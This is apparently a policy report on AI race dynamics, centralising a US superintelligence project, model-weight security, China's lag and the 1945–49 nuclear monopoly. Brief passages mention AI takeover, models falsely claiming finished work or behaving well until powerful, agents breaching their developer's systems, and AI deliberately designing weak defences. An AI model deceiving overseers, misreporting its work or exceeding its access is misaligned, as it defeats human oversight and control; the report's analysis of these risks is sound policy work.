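A single owner of all three laboratories would gain nothing from one beating the others and would bear all of their losses, so it would choose roughly the pace that the common rule sets. The figures therefore support regulating the laboratories' speed as much as merging them. Neither policy would work as well if there were a foreign competitor, which the model omits. Gan calculates that if the common rule can delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the risk falls only to 47 per cent. An American project a year ahead of a Chinese one would be in much the same position.

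In this model, safety rules alone reduce risk less than speed rules do. If every laboratory must raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, they all respond by racing harder, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. Under a common speed rule, the same increase lowers the risk to 4 per cent. The commitment that AI companies signed at the White House in September covers safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, and Gan expects it not to slow the race.

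*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that adding firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to do more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer in a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) draws two policy implications. When there are few competitors, giving each more resources can improve safety, because they then have enough for both speed and precautions. A government project that put safety first could also lead private competitors to behave more cautiously. Both implications favour public involvement, but the second concerns a public project working alongside private ones, and it assumes that officials would put safety first.

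Competitors can sometimes restrain themselves without merging. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other and can speed up or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and both firms are in danger whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high enough, each firm does best by keeping to the pace of safety research, because racing would probably destroy its future profits. At levels in between, either racing or restraint can last. Competition can also lead a firm to hold back so that others take the first risks and it can learn from their experience, according to Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) in *AI Safety and Competition*.

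Secrecy undermines this kind of restraint. If a firm can hide its latest systems for a while, it can build a large lead before its rival notices, which makes cheating more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh therefore recommend openness about internal capabilities, whereas in the older model more information makes things worse. The conclusions differ because firms in their model can respond to what they see, while teams in the older model choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, a classified American project would have a drawback whatever its intentions, because China could not check whether the project had slowed down.

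All these models assume that people respond sensibly to incentives. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this with 338 participants who raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

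The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no difference. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found robust evidence that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also chose it more than players who were ahead, but this difference was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The experiment therefore gives weak support to the idea that a leader can relax, and it also suggests that the side left behind may become more reckless.

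### Forethought's doubts about centralisation

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought have written the most careful analysis of what merging the Western projects would change. They published it in December 2024, updated it in March 2025 and call it a rough research note.

They expect a merger to reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside a single project could still compete with each other. Regulation could also slow separate companies down, so the fair comparison is between a single project and several well-regulated ones. Competition also sometimes rewards safety, because companies have a motive to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

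That last condition is hard to meet. Customers soon notice if a model invents facts or claims to have finished work it never did, but they can't tell if a model is behaving well only until it has the power to do otherwise. That failure would matter most with superintelligence, and companies probably have the weakest commercial incentive to prevent it.

Forethought finds the effect on the race with China much harder to predict. If American developers combined their computing power, they might advance faster and build a longer lead, which they could later spend on a pause. Speeding up early could therefore make the most dangerous period slower. The authors then give several reasons why this might not happen:

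- China might centralise its own efforts in response, and might do it more efficiently.
- A single project would probably be more bureaucratic.
- With fewer independent groups trying out ideas, there might be less innovation.
- China might try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan.
- China would try harder to steal the model weights, although a single project might guard them better.

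Delays caused by bureaucracy and lost innovation can make a project safer or more dangerous, depending on how close its nearest competitor is. If nobody else were building advanced AI, a slow project would be safer. With a competitor close behind, time lost to paperwork leaves the project less time for testing.

A longer lead also helps only if the people in charge are willing to use it to slow down. Forethought warns that a project created to beat China would find it politically harder to do so at the crucial moment. The Commission proposed a programme whose stated purpose is to race, so an official who wanted to halt it for six months would have to justify suspending the work Congress had funded.

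The authors' best guess is that centralisation would not do much to reduce the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and seize power. They think it would probably intensify the race with China. They also think governments could regulate the worst effects of competition among Western companies, and that competition on safety would offset some of the rest. Since they expect little gain in safety, they tentatively oppose centralisation because of the danger of concentrated power. They are much more confident that nobody should be sure centralisation would be good.

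They also list ways they could be wrong. Good regulation is hard to write for a new field, and without a single project there may be no regulation that works. China may lack the chips to keep up, in which case a merger would lengthen the American lead. Perhaps only a single project can be made secure enough, or someone might design one with checks that work, though they have seen no convincing design so far. They add that either arrangement needs a competent government to go well, whether it runs one project or regulates several. Anyone who favours regulation because officials would mismanage a state project has to explain why the same officials would regulate well.

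The most serious objection concerns the authors' estimate that the risk of catastrophe from loss of control of AI is below 10 per cent, which they acknowledge is lower than many people's. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that centralisation would remove a quarter of the takeover risk and add 4 percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. Someone who puts takeover risk at 8 per cent would oppose centralisation, because it would reduce that risk by only 2 points. Someone who puts it at 40 per cent would see a 10-point reduction for the same increase in the risk of dictatorship. Concentrated human power is also a problem only if humans are still in control.

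A higher estimate of takeover risk is not in itself a reason to favour a merger, though. If Forethought is right that a merger would intensify the race with China, it might raise the risk by a quarter instead, and the person who started from 40 per cent would have the most to lose. The greater the risk, the more the race matters, but whether a merger would help depends on how it changes the American lead and how frightened China becomes.

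### What have companies done under pressure from rivals?

Anthropic provides the clearest evidence that competition weakens safety commitments. In 2023 it promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. It dropped that promise in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Semafor also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

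Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The policy calls this a "collective action problem" and says that the situation "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected to lose ground if it ever had to pause, not because it had already paused and lost ground.

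The policy also makes caution depend on the size of the company's lead. Anthropic commits to delaying development if it has a highly capable model (roughly, one that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress) and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The formula s = D/e describes much the same behaviour. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it does not promise to.

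Competition can also raise standards under this policy. Anthropic will match or exceed its competitors' precautions, and delay its own work until it does, but only if it can verify that every competitor with such models has contained the risk.

OpenAI made a similar change earlier, in April 2025, when it wrote into its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism despite these conditions. The clause permits OpenAI to lower its standards because of a rival, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has done so.

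There is less evidence about actual safety work. The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Competition is a plausible cause, but better tools could also make reviews quicker. In December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" and moved resources into improving ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) listed advertising among the projects he postponed and did not mention safety research. The episode shows that one company's release can quickly change another's priorities, but it does not show that safety suffered.

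Companies also have a reason to exaggerate the pressure. A firm that wants fewer restrictions can blame its competitors instead of admitting that it prefers to move fast. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI put these conditions in public documents that were bound to attract criticism, and the conditions match what the race models predict. Competition seems to have weakened companies' safety commitments, but how much it has weakened their safety practices is uncertain.

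There is no clear case of a developer using its lead to slow down its research. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 came closest, but a public version of Mythos 5 was on the market by June. A company that holds back a product also loses sales without necessarily slowing its research, since it can keep using the model internally. No state project exists yet, so there is no evidence of whether officials would be any more willing to give up some of their lead for safety.

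A company that wants to stay in first place can delay for extra safety testing only as long as its lead over its nearest competitor. If it were a year ahead of China but a month ahead of another American firm, it could test for an extra month. A single American project could use the whole year, if its political leaders allowed it. Several companies could also use the year if a shared limit on the pace of development bound them all.

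## How long could the United States keep superintelligence to itself?

A single American project could use its lead for safety testing only while it still had one. Every other protection that a monopoly might offer has the same time limit, because it ends once somebody else gets superintelligence. That could happen in four ways:

- A foreign state or a criminal group steals the weights.
- The methods leak, and a rival uses them to train its own system.
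- A rival works out the methods independently.
- A developer outside American control catches up and publishes its weights.

Better security helps against theft and leaks. It can't stop a rival's own research, or stop the rival from publishing the result.

### Stolen weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, provides the usual scale for measuring AI security. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the most capable attacker a system could probably stop, and gives rough estimates of what such an attacker might spend on one operation.

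| Level | Attackers it should stop | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in their routine operations | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies, in their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

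Superintelligence would be a top-priority target for any state that feared it, so a US monopoly would need SL5 security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) defines SL5 as security that could "plausibly thwart" the most capable attackers, which is not a guarantee. Nevo and colleagues thought that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

A speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, said that frontier companies don't publish their security level. The speaker added that some weights still sat on researchers' own machines, although developers would probably confine them to data centres in time. When Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025, it said they were not meant to stop states that singled the company out. In August 2026, *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules*, published by International Business Times, reported that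 OpenAI's AI agents had penetrated the company's systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets. The leading companies can probably keep out most criminals, but nothing public suggests that any of them could withstand a determined effort by China.

*America's Superintelligence Project*, which Gladstone AI based on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, is more pessimistic. It says that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, and that the United States has no lead until it secures those labs. It adds that the Chinese government may sometimes know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government does, because American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies.

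Gladstone's most alarming evidence comes from unnamed sources. Lab insiders said that foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. One researcher described a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies saw everything. A former OpenAI researcher said the company knew about the danger and did not care, but admitted that this was a guess. Gladstone also acknowledges that most labs had improved their security somewhat since its previous investigation.

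The cases it cites from public records are less dramatic. A Chinese hacking group targeted OpenAI employees, a former Google engineer took AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, and state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key that opened customers' data. These cases show that China wants American technology and can sometimes get it, but none involved the theft of a frontier model's weights. Such a theft might never become public, because the owner might not notice it.

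### One guarded site or several?

One argument for a single state site is that thieves would have fewer places to steal the weights from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three companies has a 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is then about 27 per cent. Merging the companies into one equally secure site would cut it to 10 per cent. A core team of a few hundred people would also be easier to vet than several companies' workforces, and the state could add armed guards and classified intelligence about threats.

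However, the companies' risks are not fully independent, because they buy similar equipment from the same suppliers. One hidden flaw could expose all three, and a merger would then help less. Spies who now divide their effort among the companies would also focus on the single site. In this example, the merger makes theft more likely if that extra attention raises the site's risk above 27 per cent. A thief would also get more, because the merged project would hold every company's best ideas.

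The government could instead bring several companies up to the same standard, as Forethought proposed. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach SL5, and such an effort would not require the companies to merge. Officials could vet staff and defend buildings at three firms. That would cost more than protecting one firm, but the expense would be small compared with the trillions of dollars that Aschenbrenner expects the computing clusters to cost.

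State ownership would not quickly solve the hardware problem either. Gladstone warns that American data centres depend on Chinese components, some of which could be used for spying or sabotage, and that moving production to the United States would take years. A national project that used the existing supply chain could therefore install compromised equipment in a highly sensitive facility. Gladstone wants a new data centre designed for security from the start, and thinks construction may have to begin before anyone is sure the country needs it.

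Merging would therefore help most if officials could guard one site far better than three, perhaps because few people have the security skills needed. It would help little if the main weakness is shared hardware.

### Leaked methods

A rival that cannot steal a model may still learn how to make one. A RAND follow-up to the work on weights examines how to protect "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. Weights can be kept in one secure place, but insights are much harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An engineer who changes jobs takes some of them along without copying any files. A rival that has the methods still has to pay for its own training run, so leaked insights end a monopoly more slowly than stolen weights do.

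Gladstone notes that a large share of researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals and that Beijing is known to pressure people with family or money in China. Excluding all Chinese nationals would slow the project and push experienced people towards its competitors. It also wouldn't catch spies who are American citizens.

Rivals can gain some knowledge of a model's abilities simply by querying it. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China reported in November that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers on a large scale. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on what it took this way. They were arguing for American alternatives to Chinese models, so they had reason to emphasize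 copying over Chinese skill.

A government that sold no access to its system would end distillation from it. How much that would help depends on where China's AI capabilities come from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer distinguish what China produces with its own chips, talent and data from what it derives from the United States, including through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. They argue that policymakers should ask what would happen to the gap if American developers slowed down. If China mostly copies, it would soon run short of things to copy during an American pause, and the lead would shrink only a little. If its progress is mostly homegrown, the lead would shrink by about a month for every month of pause.

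### How far behind is China?

The latest official measurement, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking ability. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), UK AISI reports that a model the Chinese company Moonshot released in October did about as well as one Anthropic released in June, a gap of roughly four months. The institute thinks the gap has broadly held since July, when it estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

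UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains the July method. Testers gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer exercises in simulated computer networks. They then found the earlier American model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, matched American models from February on the short tasks and one from the previous November on the long exercises. The simulated networks had no human defenders. The testers also did not try to get the most out of the Chinese models, so they may have slightly overstated the gap.

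Measures of general ability give similar or somewhat longer gaps. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, combined results from many benchmarks and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in the spring. Epoch AI, a research organisation that also combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. However, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the distance between the two countries' top models had "closed almost completely".

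Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. In July another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, beat the best American models at designing web pages and other parts of software that users see, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network the same month, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. A country can catch up on popular commercial tasks and still be behind on long, difficult ones, which are probably closer to what superintelligence would require.

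The fact that any gap persists between American and Chinese models is some evidence against what Gladstone's unnamed sources said. If China regularly stole the best weights and passed them to its companies, those companies' products should have matched the American ones sooner. But Chinese intelligence services might be keeping stolen models for themselves.

All these figures compare released models. A developer may have a much stronger system that it uses only internally, and a secret state project would release nothing, so nobody outside could measure its lead. A lead of a few months could also matter more if AI takes over AI research. Progress that now takes two years might then take six months, so a six-month lead would put a rival as far behind as a two-year lead does today. But the rival would also speed up once its own models could do the research.

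### Will chip controls preserve the lead?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls make large training runs harder, which slows independent discovery. They also make stolen weights less useful, because the thief needs chips to run the model. A state with a tenth as many comparable chips could run only about a tenth as many copies, which would matter a great deal if each copy did the work of a researcher or a hacker.

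*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If so, the controls are delaying China, but only by months.

Export controls also have weaknesses. Smugglers get some chips through, and American policy has wavered. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, which earlier rules had barred. Controls also give Chinese manufacturers a guaranteed market at home. Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory, makes most of the advanced chips that American developers depend on.

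### When the follower publishes its weights

Open release could give everyone access to superintelligence, not just the two countries racing to build it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and no American agency can recall them. Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, and the House committees say this costs a few thousand dollars in computing. A single attempt at one of UK AISI's longer exercises cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and $1.19 with DeepSeek's.

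Aschenbrenner expected open models to trail the leading models by a couple of years. Epoch AI calculated in May that they have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap may still grow to what he expected, because a company that has spent hundreds of billions of dollars training superintelligence has little reason to give it away. According to the House committees, Chinese developers already lose a lot of money on their models and rely on state funds and subsidised computing power to continue.

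Beijing might also restrict foreign access to its most advanced models, and the committees cite reports that it has considered doing so. A government that regarded superintelligence as a decisive weapon would be very unlikely to let a company post it online. Open release therefore looks more likely to spread systems just below superintelligence than superintelligence itself, although those systems could help other countries build it.

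### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States has been the only country with a revolutionary weapon before. Its monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted just over four years, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

The American bomb design leaked before the monopoly began. Several Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, even though the site was isolated, the army guarded it and censors read the mail. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, separately passed on information about it. Both acted mainly out of political conviction, so higher pay would not have stopped them. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one the United States dropped on Nagasaki.

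Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building the bomb. The Soviets still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to secure the world's best ore for the United States and its allies and thought the Soviets might need 20 years to build a bomb. They found enough uranium in Central Asia and Eastern Europe. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, were much closer when they warned in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years.

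American intelligence did not heed that warning. In July 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. It repeated those dates on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. By then an American aircraft had collected radioactive debris from the explosion, which President Truman announced on 23 September.

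In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which barred the government from sharing nuclear secrets with any foreign country, including its closest partner, Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to keep cooperating after the war, but few members of Congress knew about the agreement. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. It might have done so anyway, but the Act removed its main alternative, cooperation with the United States. If a president promised allies a share in superintelligence, a later Congress could likewise refuse to honour the promise.

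An attempt to replace the monopoly with international control also failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, inspect every country, and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not surrender its veto. Each government was asking the other to take the greater risk, and the plan had failed by the end of the year.

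The remaining option was to keep the monopoly by force. Groves argued in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy an unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country could become a threat. Some air force officers also favoured a preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening one. Truman never adopted the idea. Many Americans found it immoral, and it might not have worked, because the United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, while the Soviet army was in central Europe.

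### Is AI harder to monopolise than the bomb?

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. A bomb does its damage directly when a leader orders its use, whereas AI may cause harm later, when somebody misuses a model that a company has already released. She quotes two other writers who observe that nuclear technology has no equivalent to the public release of a general-purpose technology that its users can improve.

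AI is harder to monopolise than the atomic bomb was, because someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product, whereas Fuchs could carry a description of the bomb out of Los Alamos but not its plutonium. Most of the expertise in AI also began outside the state. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, thought it was already too late for governments to monopolise AI development, because private firms held the knowledge, the intellectual property and the investment. Washington would now have to take back control of a technology that companies sell around the world, whereas in 1942 it could bring a young field into guarded sites.

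In other respects, AI may be easier to monopolize than nuclear weapons were. Uranium turned out to be common, whereas only a few firms can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, and nearly all of those firms are in the United States or friendly countries. Copying may also help a rival less. A Soviet copy of the 1945 bomb could still destroy a city in 1949, but a copied AI model might be of little use against a successor a year ahead of it. The owner of a superintelligence could also use it to guard its own weights.

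The US government might not notice for months that its monopoly had ended, and its leaders might go on acting as if no one else had superintelligence. The first Soviet nuclear test scattered debris that an aircraft could collect, but a training run leaves no similar evidence. Satellites can find a large new data centre but can't show what its computers are doing, and a stolen model could run in an existing data centre.

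If China stays four to eight months behind until superintelligence arrives, even perfect secrecy would preserve an American monopoly for less than a year. The monopoly could last longer if the American lead grows as AI takes over research, or if chip controls become much tighter, but a single theft could end it in a day. To keep a monopoly for decades, the United States would probably have to use superintelligence to stop everyone else from building it, which is close to what Groves had in mind for atomic weapons in 1946.

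## Is the world safer with one holder of superintelligence or with several?

Some people think the world would be safer if one country used its superintelligence to stop everyone else from building their own. Their main argument depends only on there being a single holder, so it applies equally whether that holder is the United States, China or the United Nations.

### The vulnerable world argument

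In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are technologies that do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, but it cannot un-invent a technology once it has drawn one.

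An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not confiscate all the glass, nor could they keep the method secret for long, because scientists elsewhere would discover it too. Most people would never build such a bomb, but a few would, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity, and they could destroy hundreds of cities.

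Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, nothing can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so much that some would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

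A more destructive weapon can threaten civilization even if fewer people are able to make it. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions, a single group would be enough to cause a catastrophe. On this view, superintelligence is worrying because it could design many kinds of weapons, so giving it to the public might also give them every easily made weapon it could invent.

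Modest limits on access would not help much. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. If that number could lie anywhere across three to six orders of magnitude, halving the supply of attackers, a drop of about 0.3 orders of magnitude, would avert disaster in only 5 to 10 per cent of cases. By the same reasoning, a government that wants to prevent misuse has to cut the number of holders from millions to a handful.

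Bostrom's most general remedy combines intensive policing with strong global governance. He sketches a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for signs of an attack. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. He says that one superpower could in theory provide the governance if it were dominant enough to impose emergency measures on everyone else.

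That is close to an argument for a monopoly, but Bostrom does not recommend one. He treats the hypothesis as an open question and says he has not weighed the drawbacks of his remedies. He also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology or interest group captured it, the regime might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live.

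A monopoly would also do little to prevent honest mistakes. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. A sole holder of superintelligence could make a similar error, and nobody outside the project would be able to check its calculations.

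### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each holder of superintelligence has a 1 per cent chance every year of causing a global catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that *n* holders all go ten years without causing a catastrophe is then 0.99 to the power of 10*n*, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 minus that. The table also gives the results for a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent per holder.

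| Holders | Ten-year risk at 1% a year each | Ten-year risk at 0.2% a year each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 18% | 4% |
| 5 | 40% | 10% |
| 10 | 63% | 18% |

If each holder has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, five holders are about four times as dangerous as one over ten years. Five would be as safe as one if each holder's yearly risk fell to about 0.2 per cent, for example because better defences stopped four catastrophes in five, while a monopolist's risk stayed at 1 per cent. But if a monopolist could build the same defences, its ten-year risk would fall to about 2 per cent and it would still be safer. The case for several holders on these grounds therefore depends on showing why defences would be better in a world with rivals.

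A monopoly could also lose its advantage by making tyranny more likely. If tyranny and catastrophe are equally bad, the gap between 40 and 10 per cent means that the monopoly is worse once it adds more than 30 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. If defences have cut every holder's yearly risk to 0.2 per cent, the gap is less than 8 points, and a much smaller increase in the risk of tyranny would make the monopoly worse. Good defences therefore weaken the case for a monopoly even if the monopolist benefits from them too.

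The assumption that the risks are independent is doubtful, because developers use similar methods and their systems might fail in similar ways. If half of each holder's 1 per cent yearly risk comes from a flaw that all five share, the ten-year risk is 26 per cent instead of 40. But if rivalry leads every holder to take more chances, and each one's yearly risk doubles to 2 per cent, the ten-year risk rises from 40 per cent to 64.

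The danger also depends on who the holders are. Adding a cautious democracy would increase it much less than adding a terrorist group, and a monopolist that nobody can check or punish might be more reckless than any of five rivals. Even a single holder with a 1 per cent yearly risk of causing a catastrophe has a 63 per cent chance of causing one within a century. Keeping the number of holders low can delay a catastrophe, but lasting safety requires the yearly risk to fall.

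### Deterrence and bargaining

Nuclear weapons are the main evidence that hostile powers can hold terrible weapons without destroying each other. Bostrom notes that only nine states have them, that no terrorist group is believed to have had one, and that nobody has used one in war since 1945. Deterrence requires that a victim can identify its attacker and strike back, and that the attacker cares about surviving. It works best with few holders, because the number of pairs that might fight rises from ten with five holders to 1,225 with 50, and among thousands of holders some would not fear retaliation.

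Having few nuclear powers was not enough by itself to make the Cold War safe. It was the mid-1960s before both superpowers had forces that could reliably survive a surprise attack, which they could do mostly because missile submarines were so hard to find. Until then, American war plans leaned more towards striking first in a crisis. Scholars still disagree about how much luck the world needed to avoid nuclear war. Bostrom considers a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Two rivals would then have been enough for a catastrophe, since each would have feared being struck first if it waited. He lists AI among the technologies that might create such a situation.

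The nuclear record therefore somewhat supports having few holders instead of many, but it is much weaker evidence that one holder is safer than two. The only nuclear attacks took place while a single country had the bomb and its enemy could not retaliate.

Several holders might also fail to reach an agreement that would benefit all of them. Suppose two holders, A and B, dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If both know that A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, A can expect 50 from fighting and B can expect 30. Any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. But if B wrongly believes that its own chance of winning is 65 per cent, it expects 55 from fighting while A still expects 50, so no division of the 100 can satisfy both. Such mistakes are likely if each side keeps its best AI systems secret.

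Fast progress can also give a rival that is falling behind a reason to fight early. If A's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent next year, B knows that A could then demand almost everything. B might fight now, while it can still expect 30, unless A can make a believable promise not to demand that much. Superintelligent systems might help rivals verify such promises, but nobody can rely on this yet.

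### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, agrees with part of the vulnerable world argument. He accepts in *d/acc* (2025) that if attack is easier than defence, spreading power leads either to catastrophe or to a "protector" who ends up ruling permanently. He proposes shifting the balance towards defence by speeding up technologies such as air filters, vaccines that any modern hospital could make, and secure software, which protect people without giving more power to a central authority.

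Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects to a well-known scenario in which a superintelligence kills nearly everyone by releasing a dozen engineered diseases. He argues that the scenario gives one side almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. In his rough estimate, cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people could cut it threefold, and stronger immune defences could cut it by a further factor of 1.5, for a total reduction of 18-fold. A person with measles infects perhaps 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so even measles would stop spreading or nearly stop.

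He is also optimistic about defending software. An attacker who alone has a superhuman bug-finder will find many ways in, but if developers have one too, they can remove the bugs before they release the code. Similarly, he thinks people could resist a superhumanly persuasive AI if they had a slightly weaker one advising them. In his view, defence becomes unrealistic mainly when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. The five-holder example needed a reason to expect better defences in a world with rivals, and his argument provides it.

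Defence still has to work against every weapon that a superintelligence could easily design, because an attacker needs only one that works. Buterin's figures for disease do not cover "mirror life", artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise, or drones the size of mosquitoes. He thinks neither would give an attacker a sudden, complete victory. His reductions also multiply as he calculates only if people install the equipment nearly everywhere, which he admits might be unrealistic on a short timeline. If the leading AI systems design the defences and are untrustworthy, they could design them badly on purpose.

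So far, AI has helped both defenders and attackers in cyber security. In July 2025 Google said that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in widely used database software before attackers could exploit it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. A year later, models were much better at both tasks. Anthropic argued in September 2026 that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

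Most published tests, including the UK AI Security Institute's, measure only attacking ability, so a model's success in them does not show whether it would beat a well-run company's defenses. If defenders get the best closed models first, they have only a few months to find and fix flaws before open-weight models catch up and anyone can download a model that is equally capable of attacking. A large company might fix its flaws in that time, but a small hospital with old equipment probably would not.

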